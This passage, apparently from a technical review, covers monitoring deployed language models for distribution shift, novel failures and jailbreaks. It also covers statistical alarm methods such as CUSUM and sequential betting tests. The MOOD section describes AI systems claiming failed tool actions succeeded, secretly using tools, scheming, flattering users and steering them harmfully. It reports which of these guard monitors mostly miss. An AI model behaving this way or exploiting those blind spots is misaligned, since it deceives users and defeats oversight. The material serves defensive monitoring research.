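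Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on toxic text in 14 languages, and its AUROC with the one-class SVM stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. They conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric mark in every language. But they split only the harmful texts by language and took the safe ones from one general collection of prompts, so the test can't show whether T3 would also flag a harmless question in Polish.

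### Failures that a guard model was never trained on

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest test of novelty scores for safety. Its benchmark, MOOD, covers whole conversations, including the model's answers. Developers train guard models on so many kinds of unsafe text that outsiders can't tell which failures are new to those models, and MOOD addresses this problem.

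Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. The users' prompts came from HH-RLHF. A language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model scored how harmful each answer was, which divided the set into safe and unsafe conversations. The researchers then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that the training set excludes:

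- jailbreaks
- deception about missing tools, where the assistant claims that a failed action succeeded
- hidden tool use, where it secretly takes an action the user didn't request
- insecure code, where it writes software with security flaws
- scheming, where its written reasoning reveals a harmful plan
- extreme sycophancy, where it flatters the user at the expense of the truth
- controlling behaviour, where it subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices

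The first four have unusual prompts. In the other three, the prompts are like those in the training set and only the answers are unusual, so a monitor that reads only prompts could not detect them. To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues used a judge model to look for them in the training data. It usually found matches in less than 2% of conversations, but in 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attribute most matches to the judge's mistakes.

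They combined the guard with two novelty scores. One is the average perplexity of the conversation under a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's last-layer vector for the final token and the corresponding vectors for the same safe conversations. The combined score is the guard's score plus a multiple of the novelty score. They chose the largest multiple that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, which requires no examples of the new failures.

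The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
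| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar kinds of failure. Averaged over only the seven new kinds, recall is 31.3% for the guard alone, 36.3% with perplexity added, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance added and 39.2% with both. The novelty scores help, but the best combination still misses about three-fifths of the new failures and nearly all of the insecure code and tool deception.

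The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises the published average by only about one percentage point, from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, the gain is about 12 points, from 44.1% to 56.3%. The ranking of the combinations is less certain, because another table in the same paper gives slightly lower results at the 1% rate, with 43.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% for both.

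### Why each score helps on different failures

Perplexity works when unusual wording runs through much of a conversation. In a sycophantic answer, many of the flattering words are improbable under a model trained on ordinary answers, so average perplexity rises. Deception about a tool may consist of one false but ordinary sentence, such as "Your playlist has been created", and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes any increase in perplexity from that sentence. Perplexity even lowered recall on the two kinds of tool deception, possibly because the tools' descriptions and outputs follow rigid formats that are easy to predict.

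To study Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in the activations of a guard based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell near the same line, so distance added little to what the guard's own score already measured. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from it, and recall on them grew most in relative terms. These gains were small in absolute terms, with recall on insecure code rising only from zero to 3.2%. This guard's largest absolute gain was on jailbreaks, where recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

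A novelty score could miss computer code even when the reference conversations are mostly ordinary chat. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can merge distinctions that don't matter in its training data, which would be another case of feature collapse. Word counts would probably reveal the code. The combined score could also hide some novelty, because the guard's high confidence that a conversation is safe can outweigh a large distance.

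Recall also depended on the choice of vector. The guard's last-token vector gave an average recall of 44.8%, compared with 39.3% to 40.6% for five alternatives that averaged the token vectors, took the maximum of each coordinate or used the model before guard training. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to guard training, which acts directly on the last token.

Two other ways of measuring uncertainty worked less well. Taking the highest score from five guard models lowered average recall to 37.1%, because their judgements were nearly the same. Feng and colleagues prompted an instruction-following model for its certainty that a conversation met a set of written principles. Adding this certainty to the guard's score gave 41.2% recall with Gemma 2 9B and slightly reduced recall with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

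Adding novelty scores to a small guard can match the recall of a larger guard with less compute. With Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both scores had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. This was not true for Gemma 2, where the smallest guard with both scores reached 34.8% and the largest guard alone reached 40.4%.

### Ordinary conversations in Swahili

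MOOD also tests conversations that are unfamiliar but harmless. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations, of the same kind as those in the training data, into Swahili. The translations are still safe, so every flag is a false alarm. The thresholds are the same as before.

| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
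| Guard with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged harmless Swahili more often than any kind of unsafe conversation in the benchmark. This could not be predicted from the published false positive rate of 1%, which applies only to conversations that resemble the reference sample. Novelty scores are meant for inputs that don't resemble that sample, and on those the false positive rate can take almost any value.

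Suppose the appliance company starts selling kettles in Tanzania, and 2,000 of its 100,000 daily conversations are in Swahili. At the rates in the table, the monitor would flag about 1,968 of these, and it would raise about half as many false alarms, 980, on the other 98,000 conversations. If staff learned to dismiss the Swahili alarms, they might dismiss a real attack too. If the company automatically blocked flagged conversations, it would refuse to serve nearly all its new customers.

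The same result would be a success for a monitor of input shift. The company's tests in English may be weak evidence of how well its assistant answers in Swahili, so the company should want to know that the language has changed. Mahalanobis distance detects this change extremely well, but it doesn't measure whether the new conversations are dangerous.

Perplexity caused far fewer false alarms, perhaps because Gemma's original training data included some Swahili. Perplexity may also have had less weight in the combined score. A multilingual encoder might cause fewer false alarms too, but MOOD doesn't include one.

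Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference sample for Mahalanobis distance cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can matter among tens of thousands because Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to directions in which the reference data hardly vary. Suppose 50,000 reference vectors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and the Swahili vectors lie 10 units away, which is 100 standard deviations. Adding 20 Swahili vectors raises the variance from 0.01 to about 0.05, and the distance falls to about 45 standard deviations.

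The change also lowers the scores of any other conversations that lie in the same direction, including unsafe ones in Swahili. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them. T3's tests include harmful texts in many languages but no matching safe ones. An operator has to test a detector on safe and unsafe prompts in the same language to find out whether it can separate them.

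Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove false positives in this way once they confirm that the flagged conversations are harmless. That seems right for a new language, which a person can recognize at once. It may be harder for more varied new uses, because 20 examples could cover only a small part of them. The company also has to collect the examples after the change begins, so its first customers in Tanzania would still set off the alarm.

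### Learning from flagged prompts

Yang and colleagues try to automate the next step with AdaptiveGuard, which trains its guard model on each novel prompt it finds. The guard is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on 19,138 prompts labelled safe or unsafe.

Its training also uses 17,176 known jailbreaks and the energy score. A penalty applies when a normal prompt's energy is above one limit or a jailbreak's energy is below another, which pushes their energies apart. Even after this training, Yang and colleagues got better detection results from the Mahalanobis distance than from energy. They measured the distance to the nearer of two groups, the safe prompts and the plainly worded unsafe ones.

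They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances and tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 normal prompts. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%. This is a strong result, but known jailbreaks had already shaped the detector's activations, which gave it an advantage over a pure novelty score. The normal training prompts were also under 100 characters, to match typical questions to a toll-road company's assistant. Many jailbreaks are far longer, so length alone might distinguish a large share of them from normal prompts.

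In separate tests on the ten kinds of jailbreak, the guard typically needed only two updates from the flagged prompts to reach its best detection rate. Its balanced score on normal prompts, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85%.

But the updates used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified. In live use, some flagged prompts would be harmless. If AdaptiveGuard treated a wave of harmless Swahili questions as attacks and trained on them, it could learn to classify Swahili as unsafe. A person should check flagged prompts before AdaptiveGuard trains on them.

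### What labels do to the space

In MOOD, labelled examples of other failures raised recall more than novelty scores did. Feng and colleagues trained guards on the original data plus six of the seven new failures, then tested each guard on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, these guards averaged 51.8% recall, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both novelty scores. Part of the improvement came from similarities between test sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming, but only from zero to 1.9% on insecure code.

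Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data each time. The AUROC on the omitted type was always at least 0.99.

| Held-out type | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Role play | 4% |
| Superior model | 0% |
| Special access mode | 0% |
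| Simulated jailbreaking | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 8% |

Appeals to ethics were the most distinct type and the hardest to catch. The low miss rates for superior model, special access mode and simulated jailbreaking are less informative than they look, because these types are closely related and two stayed in the training data when the third was left out. Many of the type labels also came from a classifier with an accuracy of just over 80%, so some prompts of the held-out type probably remained in the training data.

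Most of the jailbreaks and all of the ordinary prompts listed in the paper came from one collection, which reduces the risk that BERT only recognized their source. But the study excluded random-looking strings and prompts in languages other than English. Its results show that labels can help with new variations on familiar English jailbreaks, but the sharp drop in Llama Guard's performance shows that labels may not help much with attacks in a very different form.

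An ordinary encoder places two questions about medicines close together even if one is harmless and the other is about how to poison someone. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) use labels to retrain the encoder so that harm becomes one of the main differences between vectors. FrameShield and activation probes instead use labels to find the relevant directions in a model's activations.

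Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the encoder on pairs of texts. Training moves two harmful or two benign texts closer together and moves a harmful text away from a benign one.
2. Divide the harmful vectors into clusters, and do the same for the benign ones. The centre of each cluster is a prototype.
3. Compare a new text's cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, with its distance to the nearest benign one, d_b.

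The probability that the text is harmful is

p = exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)),

where T controls how sharply the probability responds to the difference. With T = 0.1, a text at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 has a probability of 0.98.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four benchmarks. The table gives results for three of them, along with results from a logistic regression trained on the same embeddings.

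| Benchmark | Accuracy, prototypes | AUROC, prototypes | Accuracy, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.1% | 0.986 | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 95.2% | 0.990 | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails | 80.5% | 0.877 | 82.2% |

The harmful and benign texts in each test come from the same benchmark, and WildJailbreak includes benign prompts that resemble attacks. High scores are therefore better evidence of detecting harm than T3's results on tweets. The small gap between the two methods suggests that the labels matter mainly because they reshape the embeddings, after which a simple distance works almost as well as a trained classifier. BeaverTails remained the hardest, partly because the same question can be labeled safe or unsafe depending on the answer.

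The reshaped space is specific to the data that produced it. On WildGuardMix, prototypes missed 6.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.0% of benign ones. When Qiu and Li tested detectors on benchmarks that the detectors had not learned from, prototypes missed an average of 26.1% of harmful texts and flagged 32.6% of benign ones. Logistic regression missed fewer harmful texts (16.7%) but flagged more benign ones (47.3%).

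A change in how the input arrives can cause similar problems. The fourth benchmark contains conversations in which a harmful request is spread over several turns. Qiu and Li set the thresholds on complete prompts, then checked each conversation after every turn and counted it as flagged if any check raised an alarm. Logistic regression flagged every benign conversation. Prototypes flagged 51% of the benign conversations when given only the latest turn, and 22% when given all the user's messages so far.

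Prototype distances also don't measure novelty the way Mahalanobis distance does. A text 0.90 from the nearest harmful prototype and 0.95 from the nearest benign one resembles neither group, yet with T = 0.1 it is assigned a 62% probability of being harmful. If the distances were reversed, the probability would be 38%, and a detector with a threshold of 50% would accept the text. An operator who uses prototypes should therefore also check the smaller of the two distances and treat a large value as a sign that neither label is reliable.

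## Combining signals and setting alarms

An operator who tracks prompt length, topic shares, embedding distances, perplexity and refusal rates will catch shifts that any one of them alone would miss, but each signal adds its own false alarms.

### Many tests on the same day

Suppose the appliance company runs 20 independent tests a day, each at the 5% level. On a day when nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

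1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 0.64.

In a year without any shift, the company would have false alarms on about 234 days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test now uses 0.25% instead of 5%. This limits the chance of any false alarm that day to 5%, even if the tests are correlated, but it makes each test less sensitive. The earlier two-category test's chance of detecting a rise in refund questions from 20% to 25% drops from 76% to 36%. The company would need nearly twice as many prompts to get back to 76%.

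The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The operator sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and flags the first k tests. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. Bonferroni flags only the test with 0.001, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags the three smallest because 0.007 is below 0.05 × 3/20 = 0.0075. When the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags at or below 5%. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) simulated monitoring 20 features and found a power of 0.998 without correction, 0.612 with Bonferroni and 0.912 with Benjamini-Hochberg.

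Many signals overlap, as word count and character count do, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. One remedy is to shuffle the pooled prompts many times and, after each shuffle, put all 20 statistics on a common scale and record the largest. The alarm level for every test can then be the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of shuffles. Another remedy is to merge the signals into one number. ProxyDrift takes a weighted average, and MOOD's monitors add novelty scores to a guard's score. This leaves only one test, but that test may miss a shift in a single signal.

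### Small samples and very large ones

A fixed cut-off on a distance can raise many false alarms when samples are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no shift. With the usual alarm level of 0.2, the Population Stability Index raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days with 200. The index divided each feature into ten categories, and with 50 records, chance alone gives a feature an average index of about 0.18. At least one of the 14 features will therefore exceed 0.2 on almost any day.

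Ba describes a correction for sample size that multiplies the index by nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference prompts and m is the number of current ones. When there is no shift, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of categories. A simpler formula multiplies by m alone, but it assumes the reference shares are known exactly. Using it on two samples of equal size with five categories raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

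Very large samples have the opposite problem, because tiny differences become statistically significant. If refund questions rise from 20% to 20.5%, a test with 1,000 prompts per sample will rarely detect the rise. With 100,000 per sample, it detects the rise about 79% of the time, and with a million, almost always. The p-value is correct, since the share has changed, but half a percentage point probably doesn't matter to the company. Ba recommends reporting the size of the shift, a confidence interval and each category's contribution alongside the p-value.

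Random splits of the reference sample, like those used for word counts in the launch month, help in judging the size of a shift because they show how large a distance chance alone produces. With enough traffic, though, this baseline approaches zero and even a trivial shift exceeds it, so it helps to split the sample by day as well. Suppose random splits give an average divergence of 0.0001 bits, two ordinary days in the launch month differ by 0.002 bits, and today differs from the launch month by 0.003 bits. Today's divergence is 30 times what chance produces but only 1.5 times the usual difference between days, so the company may decide to wait.

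### Why repeated looks need a different test

Live monitoring also involves repeated tests over time. Many monitors use a sliding window, such as the latest 1,000 prompts. A long window reduces noise but responds slowly. If the share of refund questions jumps from 20% to 40%, a window of 1,000 prompts shows only 21% after 50 new prompts have arrived. A window of 50 shows the full change by then, but its estimate varies much more by chance. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) notes that overlapping windows make the problem of repeated testing worse, because their results are not independent.

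An ordinary p-value is valid for a single test on a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. An operator who tests after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 5% has many chances to raise a false alarm. Testing all the data so far at ten evenly spaced times raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. A Bonferroni correction for the ten tests would keep that chance at or below 5%, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that such corrections lose power because they ignore the dependence between successive tests.

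In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored a language model that grades other models' answers and measured how often repeated testing raised false alarms. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous monitoring raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams in both datasets.

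Tests of this kind work like a series of bets. Suppose refund questions normally make up 20% of prompts. The company starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.8 after each refund question and by 0.8 after any other prompt. If nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the company checks it. If the share of refund questions doubles to 40%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 30 prompts.

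The company can change its bets as it learns, provided it sets each one before seeing the next prompt. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use this freedom to avoid choosing a measure of shift in advance. Their monitors use past embeddings, or concepts proposed by a language model, to learn how the data may have changed, then bet that the difference will continue. A separate set of normal examples provides the value expected if nothing has changed, and as few as 30 were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. On three datasets, including one from a tool that writes clinical notes, these monitors detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed measure at the same false alarm level. Monitors that bet on named concepts were fastest when the shift was narrow and easy to describe.

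### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older method that adds up small departures until they amount to an alarm:

1. Subtract the reference mean from each new value and divide by the reference standard deviation, which gives z.
2. Subtract an allowance k, so that ordinary variation tends to pull the sum down.
3. Add the result to the running sum S, and reset S to zero if it becomes negative.
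4. Raise an alarm if S exceeds a threshold h.

In symbols, S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k). Suppose k is 0.5, the alarm threshold h is 4, and six successive values of z are 0.2, −1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.1. The sum is then 0, 0, 1.0, 2.3, 2.7 and 4.3, so the sixth value triggers the alarm. A rule that flagged only single values above 3 would have missed the change, because none of the six is that large.

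A higher threshold increases the average time to a false alarm, but it also increases the detection delay, which is the time between a shift and its alarm. If the values are independent and normally distributed, k = 0.5 and h = 4 give a false alarm about every 340 values and detect a shift of one standard deviation after about eight values. Raising h to 5 increases the time between false alarms to about 940 values and the delay to about ten. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, describes the general pattern, in which the guaranteed time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only linearly.

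With 100,000 prompts a day, a threshold of 4 would cause about 300 false alarms a day if the company updated the sum after every prompt. A threshold of about 15.6 would reduce this to one a year, and the same shift would take about 31 prompts to detect. Smaller shifts need a smaller allowance, k, which is usually set to half the shift the operator wants to detect. With k = 0.5, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would hardly accumulate.

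Settings tuned on one model may fail on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it raised false alarms on 6 of the 12 dialogues without drift with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

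### SHIFT-JEV as a worked example

*SHIFT-JEV*, published in October 2026 for models that choose from a list of options, combines several signals and detectors. For each decision, it computes four kinds of signal:

- **Uncertainty:** entropy, the probability of the top option, its margin over the next one and the number of options.
- **Format:** how much probability the model gives to valid option labels rather than other text.
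- **Consistency:** how much the probabilities change when the options appear in a different order.
- **Activation distance:** how far the input's average last-layer vector lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the reference pool.

A logistic regression combines the uncertainty, format and consistency signals into a risk score that predicts errors. Consistency requires a second pass through the model, so the study used it only with the smaller of its two main models. The score excludes activation distance, which alone predicted errors hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.54 and 0.50).

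The system then runs CUSUM on individual signals, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on windows of 25 decisions, and a chi-squared test on the labels predicted in windows of 50. To limit false alarms to 5%, the researchers ran simulations on 200 streams without a shift. For example, they took the highest CUSUM sum in each stream and set the alarm level at the 95th percentile of these maxima.

The detectors ran on streams of 200 normal inputs followed by 200 shifted ones. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected, with Qwen3-0.6B before the slash and Qwen3-4B after it. "New subjects" includes banking questions and financial tweets, "no matching option" adds requests that match none of the listed intents, and "changed mix" changes the proportions of familiar news categories. "Altered options" reorders or rewords the choices, or adds a near-duplicate. The last column gives false alarms on 50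 new streams without a shift.

| Signal and detector | New subjects | No matching option | Changed mix | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, CUSUM | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| Entropy, CUSUM | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Activation distance, CUSUM | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Risk score, CUSUM | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
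| Risk score, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 97 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 33 | 3 / 7 |
| Predicted labels, chi-squared | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

Only the test on predicted labels detected the changed mix of inputs, after about 36 inputs. The other signals missed it because the model's confidence stayed the same, and because activation distance, like other novelty scores, doesn't detect a new mix of familiar inputs. A two-sample test such as MMD on the same activations might well have detected it. Activation distance missed the altered options because it uses only the input text, which didn't change.

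The researchers recommend running CUSUM on activation distance together with the label test. The pair is sensible, but each detector is allowed false alarms on 5% of streams, so together they could raise false alarms on up to 10%. Simulating both together would give a proper joint limit. The observed rates of 2% to 10% don't show that the calibration failed, since five false alarms in 50 streams can easily happen by chance at a true rate of 5%. A busy service needs stricter levels anyway. If each stream holds 400 inputs, 100,000 inputs a day fill 250 streams, and a 5% rate means about a dozen false alarms a day.

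The study tested format and consistency only as parts of the risk score, so their value as separate alarms is unknown. After an alarm, *SHIFT-JEV* answers only when the risk score is below a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge questions, 44% of the smaller model's streams had an error rate above the 10% target, compared with 98% for a system with one fixed threshold. For the larger model, the shares were 84% and 100%. On requests with no matching option, *SHIFT-JEV* did worse than the fixed-threshold system with the smaller model, with 38% of streams above the target compared with 20%.

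### What disagreement between signals suggests

When some signals move and others don't, the pattern can narrow down the cause. The table is inferred from how the representations work and is not an established diagnostic procedure.

| What moves | What stays the same | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts and perplexity | Categories | Familiar requests in new wording, or a new template | The words whose frequencies changed most |
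| Category shares | Novelty scores | A different mix of familiar uses | Whether new users have arrived |
| Embeddings | Categories | A new use inside an existing category | Prompts that a domain classifier labels "current" |
| Outputs | All input signals | A change in the model, system prompt or retrieval | Answers to fixed test prompts |
| Input signals | Outputs | A harmless shift, or different prompts with similar answers | A hand-checked sample of answers |
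| Everything at once | Nothing | A large change in traffic, or a fault in logging | The raw logs |

A signal that hasn't moved is useful evidence only if it could have detected a shift. Ba advises against drawing conclusions from a non-significant test unless it had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest change that matters. The appliance company could check this with planted prompts, as when comparing encoders.

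Li's study is one of the few to test whether two signals together can identify the cause of a change. When an AI judge's scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. To tell which, Li had the current judge regularly re-score 200 fixed answers that people had already graded. A change in the product can't affect these answers, so a new gap between the judge's scores and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed.

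When Li replaced one Gemini judge with a newer version, the method identified the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed it to the product. This result was partly guaranteed because the new judge gave higher scores and the product monitor responded only to falling scores. Li also ran a harder test, using a stricter scoring prompt with and without a real decline in the product. Li counted the judge as the correct answer in both cases because its scores were no longer reliable. The method attributed the change to the product in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none on the second.

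With only 50 fixed answers and less frequent re-scoring, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes on the first dataset to the product, because the product alarm usually came first. An operator who uses fixed test prompts should therefore run them often enough to detect a model change before it sets off the other monitors, or wait for their results before deciding on a cause.

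### Updating the reference sample

A reference sample eventually goes out of date. If the company starts serving customers in Swahili, a monitor with an English reference will keep raising alarms about a change everyone already knows about. Xie notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for systems that learn or face adaptive inputs, and that the operator may need to recalibrate after a detected change.

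Automatically updating the reference sample can hide a gradual harmful trend. Suppose requests for false refund receipts grow by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the company compares each week's 10,000 prompts with the previous week's. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a rise from 2% to 2.1% only about 8% of the time. After a year, these requests would make up more than 5% of traffic, and the latest reference sample would contain hundreds of them. Comparing each week with the launch month would easily reveal the growth.

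*SHIFT-JEV* has a related weakness. It retrains its model on new kinds of input and keeps the retrained model only if accuracy improves significantly on held-out examples, but it adds the new inputs to the reference pool either way. When it rejects the retrained model, later inputs of the same kind will look familiar even though the model handles them no better than before. The study doesn't test whether this could hide a harmful trend.

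It is safer to keep the launch-month sample permanently and add a second, more recent one. A person should read examples of any new group and check the model's answers to them before adding the group to the recent sample. The operator should then recompute the alarm levels and confirm that the monitor still detects known attacks, since Liu and colleagues found that a reference containing even 5% foreign queries could hide the same share of them in live traffic.

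### What the 2026 review found about practice

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that raising alarms is easier than handling them. In the 94 sources it covers, software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the work of choosing measures, setting thresholds and investigating causes. The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is that faults are hard to trace to one component. Thirty sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and 15 report badly set thresholds or poor alerts, which can lead engineers to ignore alarms.

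The review found 19 sources that address alert quality, for instance with thresholds that adapt over time. It still lists several open problems: repeated and false alerts, merging alerts with the same cause, choosing thresholds, excessive sensitivity at large scale, and separating real shifts from seasonal variation. These counts reflect what the sources discuss and don't measure how common each problem is among operators. Also, 39 of the review's sources are websites for monitoring tools.

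Few monitors can compare enough parts of a system to locate a fault. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into data preparation, the model, agents, servers and the surrounding application. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. An operator whose tool monitors only the model may see its answers change but be unable to tell whether the cause is a new group of customers or a broken document search.
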